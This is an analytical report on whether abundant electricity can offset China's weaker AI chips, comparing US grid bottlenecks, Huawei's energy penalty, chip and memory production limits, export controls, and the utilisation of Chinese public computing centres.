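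Solar panels and batteries avoid the turbine queue. In Texas, peak output from solar farms rose from 4 gigawatts in December 2020 to 29.8 in September 2025, and batteries went from almost nothing to 8.6 gigawatts over about the same period, according to Works in Progress. Texas builds so fast partly because it connects power plants before the grid upgrades they need are finished, on condition that they reduce output when lines are full. As in China, though, a data centre relying on solar panels and batteries would sometimes need another source of power.

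The cheapest option may be for data centres to use less power for a few hours a year. Utilities build for the hour of highest demand, which leaves many plants and lines idle the rest of the time. Long and Lee cite a Duke University study that found the existing American grid could take 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity at times of strain, or 126 gigawatts if they gave up 1%. The cuts would last about two hours on average, and in 88% of those hours the users could keep at least half their load.

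For a data centre, 0.25% of a year's electricity equals 22 hours at full power. At the rents Dylan Patel gave, the lost time would be worth $25 to $38 million per gigawatt. Building a gigawatt of new power plants costs about $1.5 billion, at the $1,500 per kilowatt that Long and Lee assume. AI also suits this arrangement better than most computing, because a company can save a half-trained model and resume later, or send users' requests to a data centre in another region.

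Utilities have begun to try it. Portland General Electric in Oregon used forecasting software, batteries and flexible demand to connect hundreds of megawatts of computing years ahead of schedule without new plants or lines, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). That is a tiny fraction of 76 gigawatts. Ostrovsky observes that data centres would already be doing this everywhere if it were easy. The spare capacity is also spread across the country, some of it in places where nobody wants a data centre. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* adds that flexible demand eases strain on the grid but does not replace firm power.

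### The cost of on-site power and the cost of waiting

A rough calculation shows why companies pay for their own power plants. The table compares a one-gigawatt data centre that buys grid power at the Virginia price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour with one that burns gas on site. It assumes that the owner of the gas plant builds 50% more capacity than the data centre needs, for backup, and writes the plant off over five years because a grid connection will eventually replace it. The middle column uses Long and Lee's construction cost and assumes 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for fuel and upkeep. The last column doubles the construction cost and assumes 8 cents, to allow for scarce turbines and inefficient generators.

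| For one gigawatt | Grid power | On-site gas | On-site gas, scarce equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the plant | none | $2.25 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Plant cost per year | none | $450 million | $900 million |
| Fuel and upkeep per year | none | $438 million | $701 million |
| Total power cost per year | $657 million | $888 million | $1,601 million |
| Cost per kWh | 7.5 cents | 10.1 cents | 18.3 cents |
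| Extra cost over five years | | $1.2 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Increase in the cost of compute | | 2.4% | 9.8% |

The last row adds each power bill to about $9 billion a year for computing equipment. Even when on-site power costs more than twice as much as grid power, it raises the total cost of compute by only about 10%.

The cost of waiting depends on whether the company has already bought its chips. If it has, a year's delay wastes about $9 billion, a fifth of what the equipment cost. On-site power would then pay for itself by opening the data centre seven weeks sooner in the cheaper case, or a little over six months sooner in the dearer one. To avoid a full year's delay, the owner could pay about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour above the grid price for five years before it lost money. (Chips in storage don't wear out, so the owner might get some of that year back at the end, but by then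 newer chips would have pushed down what the old ones earn.)

A company that can postpone its chip order loses only the profit it would have made. A landlord that rents out a gigawatt of compute for $12.5 billion a year and spends $11 billion to run it would lose $1.5 billion by waiting a year, so it might build a cheap on-site power plant but not an expensive one. A leading AI company could lose far more. Anthropic earns up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt, by Dylan Patel's account, and pays $10 to $15 billion for the compute, so a year's delay could cost it $35 billion or more in lost income, before subtracting research and other costs.

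A power shortage can therefore stop a small cloud company from expanding while barely slowing the richest AI developers. Much of the scarce equipment then goes to the companies that earn the most from each chip. Those companies keep growing, but their purchases add little to total American capacity if each turbine would otherwise have gone to another data centre.

### Limits that more power plants would not remove

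Some obstacles would remain even if electricity were abundant. Arshad reports that voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. In a survey that summer, 61% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area. Korolov (2026) found in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that many jurisdictions around the world had halted data centre construction by August. Some American states now require data centres to bring their own power, including Delaware, which adopted its rule in August.

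| Obstacle | Type | Would more generation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little firm capacity at peak hours | Physical | Yes, if it is in the right region |
| Backlogs for turbines and transformers | Physical | No, because new plants need the same equipment |
| Too few transmission lines | Physical, though permits slow construction | Only if the plant is close to the data centre |
| First-come, first-served queues | Political | No, because more plants would lengthen the queue |
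| Moratoria and lost ballots | Political | No |

The middle of the table matters most for the comparison with China. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) finds that the United States generates enough electricity overall, but that local shortages appear where data centres are built faster than power lines and grid connections. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* likewise concludes that the country can build the pipelines and gas plants it needs, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. A target for new capacity, such as OpenAI's 100 gigawatts a year, would do little about these obstacles unless the government also changed how grids approve and connect projects.

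Queue rules are probably the easiest political limit to change. Works in Progress proposes auctions for faster connection studies, so developers with serious projects could pay to move ahead of speculative ones. Several regional grid operators have already proposed letting the most urgent or most viable projects skip the queue.

Local opposition is harder to deal with, and is partly about money. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimate that data centres paid only $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused on four American grids in 2025, as Arshad reports. The unpaid $5.1 billion is less than 1% of what the largest technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year, so they could easily afford to pay it. Doing so might calm anger over electricity bills, but many residents also object to pollution and water use.

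On-site gas can make this opposition worse. After xAI put turbines in Memphis, researchers at the University of Tennessee found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, a lung irritant, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. A company that avoids the grid queue by burning gas near homes may start a year sooner, but the next town may then vote against its plans.

Companies have so far been able to respond to local bans by building elsewhere, but that would be much harder if the largest host states turned against them. CSIS expected Virginia and Texas to hold 34% of American data centre capacity by 2030, and Texas has more than 20 of the 56 gigawatts of planned on-site generation. In November, Texas elected a new governor, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa. DIGITIMES says her victory adds uncertainty for projects already delayed by grid connections and environmental reviews. A statewide restriction in Texas would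 deprive developers of the place where they have found it easiest to get power quickly.

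## Working out how much compute extra power can buy

The claim about cheap power assumes that Chinese companies can make up for worse chips by using more electricity, and Huawei already sells a system that relies on this approach. It could fail if the extra electricity costs more than China's lower power prices save, or if there aren't enough chips to use the electricity.

### How Huawei gets more out of weaker chips

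The largest AI models don't fit on one chip, so many chips share the work. Each does part of the calculation, sends its results to the others and waits for theirs. If the links between them are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. Fast links make the group work almost like a single large chip, so a manufacturer can make up for weak chips by adding more of them.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips in a network that connects every chip to all the others. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with the GB200 NVL72, which links 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. In the table, the power figures come from Tom's Hardware, and the memory totals follow from chip specifications in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The performance figures are for 16-bit arithmetic.

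| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Performance | 300 petaFLOPS | 180 petaFLOPS | 1.7 |
| Performance per chip | 0.78 petaFLOPS | 2.5 petaFLOPS | 0.3 |
| Memory | 49 terabytes | 14 terabytes | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (data moved per second) | 1,230 terabytes | 576 terabytes | 2.1 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per chip | 1.5 kW | 2.0 kW | 0.7 |
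| Power per petaFLOPS | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW | 2.3 |

Patel and colleagues put the power ratio slightly higher, at 4.1, which makes the energy per unit of compute about 2.5 times Nvidia's. The calculations below use 2.5.

The relevant ratio in such a table is power per unit of work. CloudMatrix uses about four times as much power as Nvidia's system but does 1.7 times as much work, so a factor of four overstates its disadvantage in efficiency. Comparing the power draw of single chips is also misleading, because an Ascend chip draws less power than a Blackwell chip but does less than a third of the work.

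Most of the penalty comes from the chips. Based on their ratings alone, the 910C uses 2.1 times as much energy per calculation as Nvidia's B200, another Blackwell chip. The network probably accounts for much of the rest. Nvidia's 72 chips fit in one rack, where short copper cables can connect them. Huawei's 384 chips fill 12 racks, with four more for switches, and signals have to travel between the racks as light. That takes 6,912 optical transceivers, which use power to turn electrical signals into light and back.

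Patel and colleagues argue that this design makes sense in a country with plenty of electricity. Huawei could accept a network that uses a lot of power in return for a larger group of chips, while an American company short of power might have refused. Their article sums up China's position as "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". So abundant power has already helped Huawei build a better system from the chips it has, but it hasn't given Huawei more chips.

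The power penalty also depends on the workload. CloudMatrix uses 1.9 times as much power as Nvidia's system per unit of memory bandwidth, and 1.2 times as much per unit of memory capacity. When a trained model generates an answer, memory bandwidth often limits its speed more than arithmetic does, so the penalty may be closer to 1.9. Huawei has claimed that CloudMatrix also produces more tokens than Nvidia's chips for the same nominal computing speed when running DeepSeek's R1 model. But to match Nvidia's energy use per token, it would have to produce about 2.5 times as many tokens at that speed.

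Performance was lower in tests outside Huawei. Blablová and Rahman cite measurements by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with the 76% its specifications imply.

### Newer systems from both companies

Huawei has since released the Ascend 950PR and plans to release the more advanced 950DT in the last quarter of 2026. The next chip, the 960DT, is due in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that it will have 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes per second, 2.4 times that of the Ascend 950. That would match the memory capacity of Nvidia's B300, which was released in 2025, and exceed its bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second.

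The gap in arithmetic performance between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips seems to be widening. Epoch AI's production forecasts for 2026 imply that the average Nvidia chip made this year equals 3.9 H100s and the average Huawei chip 0.6. Replacing one Nvidia chip would therefore take between six and seven Huawei chips, against about three in the CloudMatrix comparison. If each company's chips drew as much power as they did in 2025, Huawei's energy per unit of compute would be almost five times Nvidia's.

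That is probably too high as an average, because newer Nvidia chips tend to draw more power. It may be too low for Nvidia's very latest systems, because of the performance-per-watt gains Dylan Patel described. A ratio of 5 is a reasonable upper estimate to test alongside 2.5.

Huawei has also scaled back its plans for linking chips. It had planned to link 15,488 Ascend 960 chips in one system, but in September 2026 it announced a maximum of 4,096, a cut of 74%. Experts cited by the Taiwanese news site SETN attributed the change to shortages of production capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to advanced AI chips. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said the company could hardly meet demand within China. The new system would still have more than ten times as many chips as CloudMatrix 384, but Huawei's supply limits how many chips customers can link.

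### The effective price of electricity

A price per kilowatt-hour doesn't show what a company pays to get a given amount of computing done. The effective price corrects for that:

*Effective price = price per kilowatt-hour × relative energy per unit of compute*

In November 2025, electricity cost about 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour after discounts in the Chinese provinces that offered them. If Huawei chips use 2.5 times as much electricity per calculation as American chips, this is equivalent to paying 14 cents. American industrial customers paid about 9 cents, so a data centre with Huawei chips would still spend over 50% more on electricity per calculation than an American one.

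The Financial Times report on those discounts gave a much smaller penalty, with Chinese chips using 30 to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20. That makes the effective price 7.3 to 8.4 cents, which is below the American price. But American data centres use better chips than the H20. If Huawei's chips need 2.5 times as much energy as a GB200 and 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as an H20, the H20 needs 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a GB200. This estimate is rough because the two ratios may refer to different kinds of work. The smaller penalty is therefore useful for a Chinese company choosing between an H20 and an Ascend, but not for comparing China with the United States.

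The break-even ratio is the American electricity price divided by the Chinese price. Electricity for the same work costs less in China as long as the energy penalty is below this ratio. In November 2025, the ratio was 1.6 (9.0 ÷ 5.6). The table repeats the calculation with later prices.

| Chinese price | Effective price at a ratio of 1.5 | At 2.5 | At 5 | American price | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
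| 5.6 cents, discounted provinces | 8.4 | 14.0 | 28.0 | 9.0, industrial average in 2025 | 1.6 |
| 4.8 cents, Ulanqab | 7.2 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 9.6, industrial average in 2026 | 2.0 |
| 4.8 cents, Ulanqab | 7.2 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 7.5, Virginia data centre | 1.6 |
| 4.8 cents, Ulanqab | 7.2 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 5.0, eastern Texas data centre | 1.0 |
| 10.1 cents, Henan | 15.2 | 25.3 | 50.5 | 9.6, industrial average in 2026 | 1.0 |

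All of these break-even ratios are below 2.5. To match even the American average at that ratio, Chinese power would have to cost about 3.8 cents, or 0.26 yuan, which is below Ulanqab's price range. For work that depends on memory bandwidth, where the ratio is 1.9, Ulanqab's effective price of 9.1 cents is slightly below the American average but well above the price in Virginia.

The exchange can still make sense for Chinese companies at a higher effective price, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. Electricity for an American data centre that draws one gigawatt costs $788 million a year at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doing the same work with Huawei chips takes 2.5 gigawatts, which costs about $1.23 billion a year at the discounted price. A company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips would gladly pay the extra $440 million, which is about 5% of the annual cost of a gigawatt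 of American computing equipment.

### How many chips the spare power could run

Goldman Sachs forecasts that China will have 400 gigawatts of spare capacity in 2030, which is a generous estimate. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that would run 267 million Ascend chips. Keeping a 15% reserve for the grid would take up 240 gigawatts, leaving 160 gigawatts, enough for 107 million chips.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. If they draw as much power as the 910C, they will need about 2.3 gigawatts, not counting cooling. China was due to add about 100 gigawatts of dependable generating capacity that year, which is enough to power Huawei's annual output of chips roughly every eight days. At its 2026 production rate, Huawei would need about 178 years to make enough chips to use 400 gigawatts.

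Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues at the Rhodium Group (2026) reach the same conclusion by a different method in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. They estimate that China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, more than double the American figure, mainly by running underused coal plants for more hours. They divide this by the 2.5 ratio and find that it would support as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. They consider that ample to match total American compute in 2030, if China had the chips. The 280-gigawatt estimate may be too high, because much of China's coal fleet is already running when demand peaks, but even half that would power more than 90 million Ascend chips.

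The calculation can also start from compute and work back to power. Nvidia is expected to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. To match that, Huawei would have to make about 39 million chips of its current average performance, 26 times as many as it is expected to make. Those chips would draw about 59 gigawatts. Supplying that much power would be a big job, but China's grid companies could do it within a few years. Nobody expects Huawei to increase production 26-fold in that time.

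### From silicon wafers to finished chips

Chinese production has grown quickly from a low base. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman reported that Huawei had made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 of the 910B and 910C in 2025. About a million Nvidia chips had legally reached China in 2024. Blablová and Rahman expected China to stay at least one hardware generation behind and at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade. If Huawei does make 1.5 million chips in 2026, its output will have grown more than sevenfold in two years. Their forecast has still held up, because Nvidia's chips have improved so much.

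Some of the earlier growth relied on foreign factories. A chip's circuits are on a small piece of silicon called a die. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues found that most of Huawei's Ascend chips contained dies from Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer. Huawei had obtained 2.9 million of the dies through another Chinese company, despite American sanctions. TSMC has since stopped supplying that company, so further growth depends mostly on China's own leading manufacturer, SMIC.

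Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and SMIC can't buy them. SMIC uses older machines whose light has a longer wavelength, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes. Each pass takes time and adds a chance of error, which lowers the yield (the share of dies that work). Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's yields below 50%, compared with about 90% at TSMC.

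The lack of EUV machines also explains much of the energy penalty. Smaller transistors generally need less energy to switch, and SMIC has trouble moving beyond the 7-nanometre generation that it uses for Huawei. TSMC and Samsung are already shifting most of their capacity to 2 nanometres and below, according to Goujon and colleagues. (These names label generations of technology and no longer measure any part of the chip.)

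Goujon and colleagues estimate that SMIC and Huawei could produce enough dies for 1.2 million to just over 6 million Ascend chips in 2027. For the low figure, they assume that yields are very poor and that AI chips get a quarter of China's 7-nanometre capacity, with the rest going mainly to Huawei's phones. For the high figure, they assume that half the dies work and half the capacity goes to AI chips.

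A short calculation reproduces both ends of the range. It uses the 50,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to reach in 2025, an assumed 80 dies per wafer, an assumed 20% yield, and the two dies in each 910C.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per year | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Dies, at 80 per wafer | 48 million | 48 million |
| Dies for AI chips | 12 million (25%) | 24 million (50%) |
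| Dies that work | 2.4 million (20%) | 12 million (50%) |
| Finished chips, at two dies each | 1.2 million | 6 million |

The low case is below what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so it is probably too pessimistic. In the high case, 6 million chips would draw 9 gigawatts. If they matched the average performance of Huawei's 2026 chips, they would equal about 3.5 million H100s, or 15% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. Even if they were twice as fast, they would equal less than a third of Nvidia's output. This calculation doesn't depend on the price or supply of electricity, apart from the small amount that the factories use.

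### Memory and software

Working dies also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the shortage of it is worse. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make about 85% of the world's HBM, and the American company Micron makes the rest. The United States has restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024. Before then, Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks, which Patel and colleagues calculated was enough for 1.6 million 910C chips. That is about eight stacks per chip, so the 6 million chips in the high case would need 48 million stacks, nearly four times the stockpile.

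The main Chinese memory maker, CXMT, aimed to begin mass production of HBM3, an older type of HBM, in 2026, but Goujon and colleagues consider its ability to deliver unproven. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei is developing its own memory and will present a design at a chip conference in February 2027. The design has twice as many data connections as the current standard. A conference paper can show that the design works, but not that it can be mass-produced.

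The severe shortage has raised prices. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that the price of a board with the 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000 in September, and that the price of the coming 950DT rose 20 to 50% in two months, to over 250,000 yuan ($37,000). Chinese companies were paying several times as much for HBM as buyers elsewhere.

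These increases are much larger than the saving on power. A 910C in a CloudMatrix uses about 12,750 kilowatt-hours a year, so a gap of 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour between American and discounted Chinese prices saves about $430 a year per chip. The board's price rose by about $3,000 in eight months, equal to almost seven years of that saving.

By November the shortage had worsened. Huawei asked some customers to find their own memory for the 960DT, according to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), which summarises an investigation by The Information. A broker in Shenzhen put the price of one stack of HBM3E, a newer type, at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a 960DT needs eight stacks, as a 910C does, its memory alone would cost about $32,000. The investigation relied heavily on anonymous dealers, so the exact price is uncertain, but the rise is consistent with the increases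 Reuters found.

Software reduces what the finished chips can do. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, the software Nvidia introduced in 2007 for running calculations on its chips. Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN, in 2019, and developers reported frequent crashes and poor documentation. Blablová and Rahman found that many Chinese companies used Ascend chips to run trained models and saved their Nvidia chips for training. Huawei has sent engineers to help large customers convert their programs and wants Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

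Poor software reduces the useful work from every chip and every kilowatt-hour, so it also raises the effective price. If Huawei's chips reached a fraction of their rated speed only 80% as large as Nvidia's chips did, a ratio of 2.5 would become 3.1. Software can improve without new factories, unlike yields or memory, and better software would also speed up chips already running.

Chinese developers say they lack compute. In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that China's gap with the United States was mainly in computing resources, and that Chinese companies were far from being able to train models as large as the biggest American ones. Chinese companies have an interest in saying this when they are seeking investment or access to foreign chips. Still, the complaint suggests that cheap electricity is not making up for weak chips.

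### Chips from abroad

China could escape many of these limits by importing more chips, but that depends on both the US and Chinese governments. In 2026, each has at times allowed sales that the other blocked.

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200, which does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but has more and faster memory. Nvidia needed a licence for each sale and had to ship the chips through the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips. If each had bought 100,000, the total would have been a million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to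 produce in 2026.

Few of those chips reached the mainland, because Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese ones. In July the American official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). That month Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought it wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training chips while keeping self-sufficiency as the goal. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, and several large internet companies eventually received about 10,000 chips each.

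Supply from the US then stopped again. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the US government had issued new export rules the day before.

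AsiaOne also carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kessler's testimony implies that nearly all of them must have arrived after mid-July, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of these sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that is $4,000 each. At an assumed price of $25,000, it would have covered about 96,000 chips. Nvidia may have recorded other sales elsewhere or not yet counted them as revenue, or the stock in Hong Kong could be much smaller than reported.

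Hong Kong, where these chips are held, is one of the few parts of China where electricity is a real obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* notes that Hong Kong can't power the chips that have to stay there. Running 600,000 H200s would take about 0.8 gigawatts, including cooling. Inner Mongolia sends more than ten times that much to other provinces, but Beijing's import limits keep these chips in Hong Kong.

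### How a change in the rules would alter the value of power

If both governments allowed unlimited imports of Nvidia's best chips, Chinese electricity would become far more useful. A Chinese data centre using those chips would have no energy penalty, so the ratio in the effective price formula would fall to 1. Power in Ulanqab would then cost half the American average for the same work. More importantly, companies could buy chips to use the extra power.

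Ten more gigawatts for computing equipment would add almost nothing to China's compute today. With unlimited chip imports, that power could run about 5 million GB200-type chips, equal to about 12.5 million H100s. That is nearly three times the compute that the Institute for Progress estimated China had access to in October 2026. The equipment would cost $400 to $500 billion at American prices, so Chinese companies could not buy it all at once.

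Such imports would also slow the American build-out, because five million chips would be most of Nvidia's expected output for 2026 and its manufacturers can't expand quickly. Some American data centres are waiting for power anyway, and Nvidia would have good reason to send chips to the customers who could switch them on soonest. China's fast grid connections would then be a serious advantage.

The production figures don't support Huang's argument that abundant energy makes up for chips, because China can't yet make nearly enough chips to use the power it has. Its electricity would shift the balance most if the controls were lifted. Looser rules on memory would have a similar but smaller effect by letting Huawei finish more of the chips for which SMIC can make dies.

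The US Congress is considering a change in the opposite direction, the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing restricted chipmaking machines in China or selling spare parts for them. Lawmakers may add it to the annual defence budget bill. Goujon and colleagues warn that without this maintenance the machines at SMIC and CXMT could degrade and eventually fail. They also note that China could retaliate by restricting the metals and magnets that foreign toolmakers need. If the bill passed and allied governments enforced it, Chinese chip production could fall while the country's power supply kept growing.

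## Checking how much of China's public computing capacity is used

China could also do more computing without new chips if many of its existing ones are idle. Since early 2025, journalists have reported utilisation rates of only 20 to 30% at public computing centres, which are AI data centres that local governments or state companies built or backed. Journalists still repeat that figure, but it is well over a year old and its sources never said exactly what it measures.

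### Four rates for one data centre

People in the industry use "utilisation" for at least four different measures. The table applies them in turn to a hypothetical data centre with space for 10,000 AI chips.

| Measure | What it counts | Rate | Chips remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks filled | Spaces that hold equipment | 80% | 8,000 |
| Chips rented | Installed chips that a customer has hired | 70% | 5,600 |
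| Hours busy | Rented time in which the chips are running a job | 80% | 4,480 |
| Share of peak achieved | Calculations done, compared with the chips' theoretical maximum | 40% | 1,792 |

The owner could advertise a rate of 80% and a critic could say that the centre does 18% of the work it has space for, and both would be right. Rates quoted without a definition therefore can't be compared.

The share of peak is low even in good clusters, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 2025), a think tank under China's industry ministry, found that 40 to 50% counts as good when training a model. A 25% share of peak would therefore be mediocre, whereas a centre with only 25% of its chips rented out would be in serious trouble.

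The relevant measure for the balance of compute is the share of installed chips doing paid or useful work, which is 56% in the example (70% × 80%). There is no official norm for this share, but the successful Chinese centres that CAICT singles out report over 80%. A range of 60 to 80% seems reasonable for a commercial cluster after its first year. New buildings start lower, and *GDS Q3 2026* (Sean, 2026) reports that halls at the Chinese operator GDS take 12 months to fill.

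### The rush to build

In February 2022 Beijing launched "East Data, West Computing", a programme to move data processing from the crowded east to inland regions with cheap energy. It has eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes it as China's fourth national transfer of a resource, after water, electricity and gas. By June 2024 the state had directly invested 43.5 billion yuan in the hubs, and total investment had passed 200 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China invests over $6.1b in major computing hubs* (2024).

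The programme began before ChatGPT, and its hubs were meant for data of every kind. The AI boom then led to a second wave of building, much of it outside the hubs. Companies and local governments announced over 500 data centre projects between late 2023 and early 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* Reuters (2025) found in government procurement documents that state spending on computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. The state had spent another 12.4 billion by July 2025, most of it in Xinjiang in the far west.

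In April 2024, Shan Zhiguang of the State Information Centre warned that local governments were following suppliers' sales plans instead of demand, which could create a glut, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024). Three months later, a national action plan posted on 中国政府网, the central government's website, called for at least 60% of the country's data centre racks to be filled by the end of 2025. Under the plan, cities were not to plan new clusters if their existing centres were less than half full after a year.

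### What the published figures measured

In March 2025, MIT Technology Review repeated claims in the Chinese press that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. In July, Reuters cited four sources in reporting utilisation of around 20 to 30%. The two figures are consistent, but they may not be independent, since Reuters' sources could have seen the same press reports.

| Figure | What it covers | What it measures |
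|---|---|---|
| 63%, in 2024 | The eight hubs | Probably racks filled |
| At least 60% by the end of 2025 | All data centres (a target) | Racks filled |
| As little as 20%, in March 2025 | Newly built capacity | Undefined |
| 20 to 30%, in July 2025 | Mainly centres backed by local governments | Undefined |
| Over 80%, since January 2023 | One computing centre in Ningbo | Undefined "use rate" |
| 40 to 50% | Well-run training clusters | Share of peak achieved |

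The official 63% and the unofficial 25% can both be right. If 63% of racks hold equipment and customers hire 40% of that equipment, the combined rate is about 25%. Much of the confusion comes from translation. TechRadar's *China is spending billions on eight national datacenter hubs* calls the 63% a "utilization rate". Sixth Tone describes the government's target as getting 60% of data centres online, but the Chinese text refers to racks.

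State spending grew faster than project cancellations after 2023, so the rise in cancellations doesn't show that projects became more likely to fail. Reuters found 11 cancellations in 2023 and over 100 in the following 18 months, about six times as many per year. Over the same period, cancellations per billion yuan of state procurement fell from 4.6 to about 2.7.

Electricity use gives a rough indication of how fully China's data centres are used nationwide. According to Li, China's computing centres used about 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of 19 gigawatts. That is about 60% of the 32 gigawatts of data centre capacity that Selvaraju and colleagues counted at the end of the year. This suggests that China's data centres in general were not mostly empty, but it is weak evidence about the use of AI chips in public centres, because idle servers also draw some power and the totals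 include ordinary cloud computing.

CAICT reached a similar view in November 2025. It found that use varied widely and was a particular problem at centres led by local governments and state investment companies.

### Why public centres stood idle

Distance is the most familiar explanation. Reuters reported that data moved too slowly between western centres and eastern users for AI tasks that need an immediate response. The government wanted delays of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, and a project manager told Reuters that many remote sites had missed the target. Huanqiu's *算得快更要用得好* (2025) reports that connections between the national hubs had met the target by June 2025. Both accounts can be true, because many centres, including those in Xinjiang, are outside the hubs.

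A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a data centre 2,000 kilometres away adds at least 20 milliseconds to a round trip. CAICT puts the acceptable delay at about 50 milliseconds for a text chat, 100 for conversation with a robot and 200 for generating images. A good long-distance link would therefore be fast enough for much AI work, and training a model doesn't need quick responses.

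Many remote centres aren't equipped for training either. According to CAICT, training a large general-purpose model takes a cluster of 10,000 or more high-end chips. Many local centres have around 100 petaFLOPS, equal to about 100 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. That is enough to adapt a small model for a local hospital or factory, but such customers are hard to find in a thinly populated region.

Several centres also bought chips that didn't suit their customers. The Star reports that officials tacitly told many government-backed projects to prioritise Chinese processors when most developers wrote their programs for Nvidia's. Other centres combined several brands. A customer who needs 1,000 identical chips can't use a centre that has 300 each of four kinds, even if all of them are idle.

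Demand changed while the centres were being built. Sixth Tone reported that of 144 companies that registered large language models with the Chinese authorities in 2024, only about 10% were still investing in large-scale training. DeepSeek had released a strong model that anyone could use, so most of the others adapted existing models instead, which takes far less computing.

Local governments had little reason to find out what customers wanted. The project manager told Reuters that these governments and their investors expected state bodies to buy the capacity, and a source quoted by The Star said that planners hardly considered how a centre would operate after it opened. CAICT calls this putting construction before operation. A local government that pays for a building and its chips can announce the project as soon as it opens, while the losses from having no customers appear later.

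China's main planning agency began a national review in early 2025. It barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects and planned to require new ones to have a customer's purchase agreement and a minimum utilisation rate. Some cities now pay for use instead, by giving local companies vouchers to spend on computing.

### A national network to sell the surplus

Beijing's main remedy is to connect the centres and sell their spare capacity through a state-run cloud service. A customer would state how much computing and network capacity a job needs, and the service would choose where to run it. Chen Yili of CAICT told a conference in June 2025 that the government was aiming for standardised connections between public computing centres nationwide by 2028.

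The first difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of the available computing capacity. In January 2026 CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* described the problem of sharing capacity between regions, owners and types of chip as one where users can't find it, can't move work to it and can't use it well ("找不着、调不动、用不好"). Telecoms companies, provinces and cities had each built their own platforms, which formed separate local networks.

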